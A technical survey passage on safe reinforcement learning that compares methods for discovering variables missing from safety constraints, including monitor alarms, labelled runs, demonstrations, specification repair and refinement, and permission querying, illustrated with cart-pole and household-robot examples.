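Hazard analysis starts from losses, so it can find variables that appear in neither the model nor the predicate. The table above includes motor temperature, which is missing from the simulator, because someone asked how the equipment could break. The team can then add temperature to the simulator and measure structural coverage again.

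But STPA's results depend on who answers its questions. If nobody on the team knows that the motor can overheat, the hazard list will omit temperature too, and a predicate that limits only angle and position will look complete when checked against that list. People who did not write the predicate, such as the technician who repairs the motors, are more likely to notice what it leaves out.

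## Finding and adding the missing conditions

If a hazard analysis misses a variable, the team may still learn about it from failures, an expert's behavior, or questions the agent asks its user. Researchers have automated all three methods, which differ in the information they need and in whether they can add a variable that nobody named.

The question in the table applies to a variable like the cart's position, which is in the simulator's state but missing from the angle-only predicate. A variable missing from both, such as the motor's temperature, is much harder to add.

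| Method | Information it needs | Can it add a variable from the state? | Must a failure happen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from a monitor's alarms | Runs that set off the alarm | Only if its effects later set off the alarm | Yes |
| Learn from labelled runs | A verdict of safe or unsafe on each run | Yes | Yes, but a simulated or old one will do |
| Learn from demonstrations | Expert runs and the reward | Yes, if the learner receives it as an input | No |
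| Repair a specification | A run that breaks a written assumption | Yes, but only to relax a rule | No |
| Refine a specification | Runs that fall short of the specification | Yes, if its effects make runs fall short | Yes |
| Forbid changes by default | A list of variables, a model and a person to ask | Yes | No |

### Learning from a monitor's alarms

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, consider a safety monitor that sometimes reports an unsafe state as safe. This can happen because the surroundings have changed or the system has been damaged. They call these missed states "hidden unsafe states".

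Ro and colleagues use an inverted pendulum as their test system. It is a 1 m bar with a mass of 2 kg, which the agent pushes left or right with a force of 2 N. The controller learns which pushes to choose while a safety estimator learns from the monitor which states are unsafe. The estimator then produces an action mask, which marks the pushes that the controller should avoid. The researchers also modify the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. One way to do this is to exclude masked actions when choosing the best next action.

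Alarms can reveal that a state the monitor accepts is unsafe. Suppose the agent can push the top of a uniform bar with a force of up to 2 N. Beyond a lean of about 11.5°, gravity turns the bar more strongly than this push can, so a bar at rest at 15° will fall whatever the agent does. A monitor that raises the alarm only at 30° treats that state as safe. But every run that passes through it soon sets off the alarm, so the estimator can learn to mark it as unsafe.

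This fault is a lack of look-ahead. An omitted variable is harder to find this way, because a cart that rolls off its track with the pole upright never sets off an angle alarm. An estimator that learns only from alarms gets no evidence that the end of the track is unsafe, unless the crash also knocks the pole over.

Violations fell by 37%, and the controller learned faster. The reduction is useful, but most violations remained, and the figure does not distinguish hidden states caused by missing look-ahead from those caused by a loose threshold or an omitted variable.

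Ro and colleagues do not yet know how to ensure that the estimator marks every truly unsafe state, even if it also marks some safe ones. Without that guarantee, the mask can have the same gaps as the monitor. They also want a way to use what the estimator has learned to correct the monitor.

Structural coverage can partly show how to correct the monitor. An engineer can change one input to the estimator at a time and see whether the output changes. If moving an upright cart from the centre to 2.5 units changes the output from "safe" to "unsafe", the estimator depends on position, and the monitor probably should too. The position where the output changes is a first guess at the limit.

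### Learning from labelled runs

A person who sees a cart fall off its track can label the run unsafe without having listed position as a hazard. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses such labels to train a safety model. Each run, or part of a run, has a single label, safe or unsafe. The learner is not given the cost function, the budget or even the number of constraints.

The difficulty is to work out which step deserves the blame. Let $p_t$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the run is still safe after step $t$. The model gives each step a score

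$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}},$$

with $p_{-1} = 1$. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability that the whole run is safe. If the estimates over four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, the scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the third step gets nearly all the blame.

Training adjusts the scores until their products match the labels. Runs of different lengths are needed to identify which step was at fault, because a single unsafe run doesn't contain enough information. If a run is safe up to step 80 and unsafe by step 90, the fault is between those steps. Low and Kumar assume that the estimated probability never rises during a run, which suits failures that can't be undone, such as a crash.

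#### From scores to a policy

Low and Kumar then train the agent with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises the average cost and adjusts the penalty as it learns. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \hat P^{\Delta}_t\right] \ge \log 0.9.$$

Without the discount factor $\gamma$, any policy that satisfies this constraint would have an average estimated probability of safety of at least 0.9. Discounting removes that guarantee because every term in the sum is zero or negative, and discounting shrinks the later ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step at time 500 that halves the probability of safety contributes only −0.005, while the limit is −0.105. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint despite many slow failures, such as a cart that takes ten seconds to drift off its track.

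#### Results on twelve control tasks

Low and Kumar tested the method on twelve simulated tasks with a true cost budget of 25 per run. The table shows results on four of these tasks for the method and for an agent that was given the true cost and budget.

| Task | Reward and cost, constraint known | Reward and cost, constraint learned | Runs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 and 14.4 | 2,885 and 19.5 | 4,657 |
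| Half Cheetah | 3,008 and 2.1 | 2,373 and 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 and 29.1 | 1,611 and 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 and 10.3 | 2,211 and 24.1 | 5,735 |

The average cost stayed within the budget on all twelve tasks, but some of the eight agents trained on Walker2d probably exceeded the budget of 25. Their costs averaged 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9.

A simpler model that estimated a cost for each step and a single budget did much worse. On Hopper, its agents had an average cost of 284, even though Low and Kumar gave it twice as many labelled runs. They point out that adding the same amount to a run's total cost and to the budget leaves the predicted verdict unchanged, so the labels cannot determine either number.

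The learned scores attribute the failure mostly to the steps just after the accumulated cost passes 25. This makes sense when a single event causes the failure, but it is less helpful for a budget, because the step that crosses the limit may be no worse than the 25 costly steps before it.

#### What the labels can teach

The scores depend on the current state and action and on a summary of the history, so the method can add any variable in the state and some unrecorded variables that can be inferred from the history. For example, a motor's temperature depends largely on how hard it has been working, so a model could learn to predict overheating from the history of pushes. It could not learn that dust had blocked the cooling vents unless some measurement showed it.

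In the experiments, a script computed each label from the true cost, so the labels never left out a kind of failure, as people's labels might. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *TraCeS*, also tests the method with noisy and inconsistent labels. Those tests are relevant to a tired or careless labeller, but not to a team that always ignores the end of the track. That team's labels would be consistent, and the model would learn from them that leaving the track is safe.

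The method also needs thousands of labelled runs, including unsafe ones, though not all of them have to be new. Low and Kumar trained the model on stored runs to about 95% accuracy before the agent started learning. A simulated search for uncovered failures could supply more examples. But the agent reaches new states as its policy changes, so Low and Kumar kept collecting labels and retraining the model.

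### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning compares an expert's behavior with the behavior that would earn the most reward, and looks for a constraint that explains the difference. For example, if the expert avoids the end of the track when going there would earn more reward, the method could infer a limit on the cart's position without any cart having to crash. Low and Kumar note that the method needs demonstrations that are both safe and good at earning reward, which can be hard to collect.

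Suppose the reward favours driving right. An expert drives right at 1 unit per second, then brakes and stops at position 2.0. An agent maximising only reward would have kept going, so something other than reward must have made the expert stop. If the learned constraint can depend on position, "stay left of 2.0" explains the stop. This limit is stricter than the true limit of 2.4, but it is sound at that end of the track.

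Suppose the designer gives the constraint only the cart's velocity as input, to make learning easier. The demonstrations contain every speed from 0 to 1 unit per second, so the constraint must permit all of those speeds. The strictest possible limit is therefore 1 unit per second, and a cart can run off the track at that speed.

More demonstrations would not help. A cart can be off the track at any velocity, so a velocity-only condition is sound only if it rejects every state. The designer's choice of inputs determines the set $J$ of variables that the predicate can depend on, and the learner can only pick the best predicate within that set. A learner given only position could learn where the track ends, but not a speed limit that the expert was also obeying.

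The obvious remedy is to define the constraint over every state variable. Learning it then requires more varied data, because several constraints may explain the same run. One demonstration does not show whether the expert stopped because of the cart's position or the pole's lean at the time. Demonstrations of several tasks help rule out some of these explanations. If experts who drive left, drive right and balance in place all stay within 2 units of the centre, a limit on position explains all three behaviours.

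Demonstrations can also contain no evidence of a limit. If the reward is only for balancing, an expert who stays in the centre loses no reward by avoiding the edge. The expert's behaviour is then consistent with the reward alone, so the learner has no basis for inferring a constraint.

### Revising a written specification

A learned model can be hard for an engineer to read. Two recent methods instead revise the written specification, in opposite directions.

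#### Repair after a broken assumption

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* splits a specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. In its main example, the guarantees require a mine pump to run when the water is high and to stay off when methane is present, because of the risk of explosion. One of the written assumptions is that high water and methane never occur together.

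A revision starts when a monitor sees an assumption fail, for example when methane appears while the water is high. The method then works as follows:

1. Pause the agent.
2. Weaken the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. Check whether any controller could still meet the guarantees.
4. If none could, weaken the guarantees too.
5. Build a new shield and let the agent continue.

In the mine, no controller can both run the pump and keep it off, so the method changes the pumping rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". The original rule did not mention methane. The method can add a variable to a rule in this way, but only one that the specification already names somewhere.

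It also adds the variable in order to relax the rule. The paper proves that every run that met the old guarantees meets the new ones. If $P$ is the set of states that the old guarantees accept and $P'$ the set that the new ones accept, then

$$P \subseteq P', \quad\text{so}\quad P \cap F \subseteq P' \cap F.$$

The repair does not cover any failures that the specification previously missed, and it may leave new ones uncovered. For instance, the new pumping rule allows high water for as long as methane is present, which may flood the mine.

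The method is meant to keep a shield working when its model of the surroundings is wrong, and it does that well, so this is not a defect. When the assumption failed during testing, agents with the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every run, while agents with a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees never did. The adaptive shield also replaced 19% of the agent's actions, compared with 40% for the fixed shield, and the agents earned nearly the same reward.

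This would not help a cart-pole shield that checks only the pole's angle. If no assumption concerns the track, a cart that leaves it violates no assumption, so no repair begins. If someone had written the assumption "the cart is always on the track", leaving the track would trigger a repair, but the repair would start by weakening the assumption to allow carts off the track.

#### Refinement after poor learning

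*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that makes a specification stricter if the trained agent satisfies it too rarely (in the experiments, in less than 99% of runs). The specifications describe tasks of the form "reach this region while staying within these safe states", which a designer can join in sequence or offer as alternatives.

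AutoSpec tries several changes and keeps the first that raises the success rate above the threshold. It can shrink the goal region or the safe region, add a waypoint, exclude starting states that usually lead to failure, or open a different route. Any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the safe set can only shrink and the revision cannot allow failures that the old specification ruled out.

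The step that shrinks the safe region collects the last few states of each run that ended in a violation, draws the smallest convex shape around them and removes that shape from the safe region. In one test, agents often failed in a narrow passage between rooms. Removing the shape around the last ten states of the failed runs made agents take a longer, wider route, and the success rate rose from 30% to 75%.

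The convex shape covers all the state variables, including those the original rule left out. If carts with falling poles often happened to be near the right end of the track, the shape would restrict position as well as angle.

When a cart leaves the track with its pole upright, the angle-only rule records no violation, so the step above has no data to use. AutoSpec can still respond if these runs lower the success rate. Suppose the task is to keep the pole up for 500 steps and the simulator stops when the cart leaves the track. Those runs never finish the task, so the success rate drops and AutoSpec looks for a change. It might, for example, exclude starting states in which the cart is already moving outwards. If the simulator instead lets the cart roll on forever, the success rate stays high and AutoSpec changes nothing.

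A single convex shape also fits this problem badly. Suppose some carts leave the track at the right end, moving right, and others at the left end, moving left. The smallest convex shape around both groups stretches across the whole track and includes a cart at rest in the centre, which is the safest state. AutoSpec would probably discard this change, because no agent could succeed under it. An engineer could avoid this by drawing a separate shape for each group.

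AutoSpec needs runs that succeed as well as runs that fail. On a map of 100 rooms, it raised the success rate from near zero to about 60% when it used a learning algorithm that explored one part of the task thoroughly before moving on. With an algorithm that spread its effort over all parts at once, some parts had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine those parts. Ambadkar and colleagues report this limitation, which makes the method least useful when an omitted variable causes every run to fail.

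### Forbidding changes by default

Except for demonstrations, these methods work only after something has gone wrong. A more cautious designer can forbid the agent from changing any variable until someone permits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy starts the same way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) adds a way for the agent to ask for permission.

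They describe the world as a list of features, such as the robot's location, the state of each door and the cleanliness of each carpet. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- free features, which it knows it may change
- locked features, which it knows it must not change
- unknown features, about which nobody has told it anything.

When the robot plans, it treats unknown features as locked and rules out every state in which a locked feature differs from its starting value. As long as its model is right, it cannot damage a vase just because its user forgot to mention vases.

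In one example, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door and, in some cases, moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot could ask about every object in the building, but most answers would not affect its plan. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best plan under some set of permissions would change that feature.

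To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change everything and notes which unknown features the plan changes. It then plans again with various combinations of those features locked and notes any new ones. It stops when no new features appear. In the example, this leaves out a box and a door that lie off every useful route.

#### Which question to ask first

Sometimes the robot has no plan that is known to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the shortest series of questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

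Suppose the robot must open a door and then cross one of two carpets. It assigns probability 0.5 to the door being free and 0.6 to each carpet being free. These numbers come from one of their examples, which uses abstract features instead of a door and carpets.

If the robot asks about the door first, there is a 50% chance that it is locked and the robot can stop after one question. If the door is free, it asks about a carpet. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes and it stops after two questions. Otherwise it asks about the other carpet and stops after three. The expected number of questions is

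$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7.$$

It may seem more natural to start with a carpet, because the answer is more likely to be yes. If that carpet is free, the robot needs one more question, about the door. If it is locked, the robot asks about the other carpet, and if that is free, about the door as well. The expected number is then

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2) = 2.24.$$

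Asking about the door first is better because both routes need it, so a single "no" settles the matter.

Finding the best series of questions is slow. On maps with 14 carpets, an exact search took about 41 seconds per question. Zhang and colleagues propose two faster methods, which favour questions that rule routes in or out. Both needed nearly as few questions as the exact search.

#### What caution costs

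A robot that leaves unknown features alone can also perform worse. If it already knows a safe but slow route, each of those features may be a shortcut it could have used. Zhang and colleagues (2018) consider a robot that can interrupt its user only once. Their method chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better the robot would have done by asking something else.

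Suppose the safe route takes 12 minutes, a route over a carpet takes 4, and a route through a closed door takes 6. The robot can ask whether it is allowed to use one of the two shorter routes, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door was allowed, so it takes the safe route and loses 12 − 6 = 6 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet was allowed, so it loses 12 − 4 = 8 minutes. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

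Asking the user takes time and patience, whereas methods that learn from violations require failures. For a household robot, asking seems better. The advantage is less clear for the cart, because the agent cannot balance the pole without moving the cart. If position is locked, no policy is safe, so the agent has to ask whether position may change. A user who can answer only "free" or "locked" will say "free", and the cart can then run off the end of the track.

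The user needs to be able to answer "yes, up to 2.4 units". Zhang and colleagues discuss limits of this kind, such as letting the robot move a box only a short distance. The robot must then plan for every relevant combination of values, which in the worst case is as much work as listing every state. The question is still useful because it makes someone think about position before the first crash, and the user can write the answer directly into the predicate.

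### Variables that are on nobody's list

Both papers on asking permission assume that the robot starts with a list of features and that only the robot can change them. If motor temperature is not on the list, the robot cannot ask about it, and it may overheat the motor while every listed feature keeps its permitted value. The method also does not cover a child walking into the room, because the robot did not cause that change.

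In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes, 2019), the agent starts out unaware of some factors that are critical to success. It learns of them through exploration and with an expert's help, and adds them to its model. In the experiments, the agent learned faster when it kept what it already knew each time it discovered a new factor than when it started again.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to adding a variable that nobody named at the outset, although an expert can still name it, for example by telling the agent that the motor is too hot. Innes proves that the agent's behavior eventually becomes nearly optimal. This guarantee concerns reward after enough learning, so it does not limit how many motors burn out before then.

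Sometimes it is easier to make the missing variable harmless than to add it to the predicate. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider agents that lack information about the damage they cause, such as a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box. They propose both learning from the user's feedback and changing the environment to prevent the damage. For the cart, a technician could fit padded stops at both ends of the track. If hitting a stop breaks nothing and the cart can carry on, reaching the end of the track is no longer a failure, and the angle-only predicate no longer needs a limit on position.
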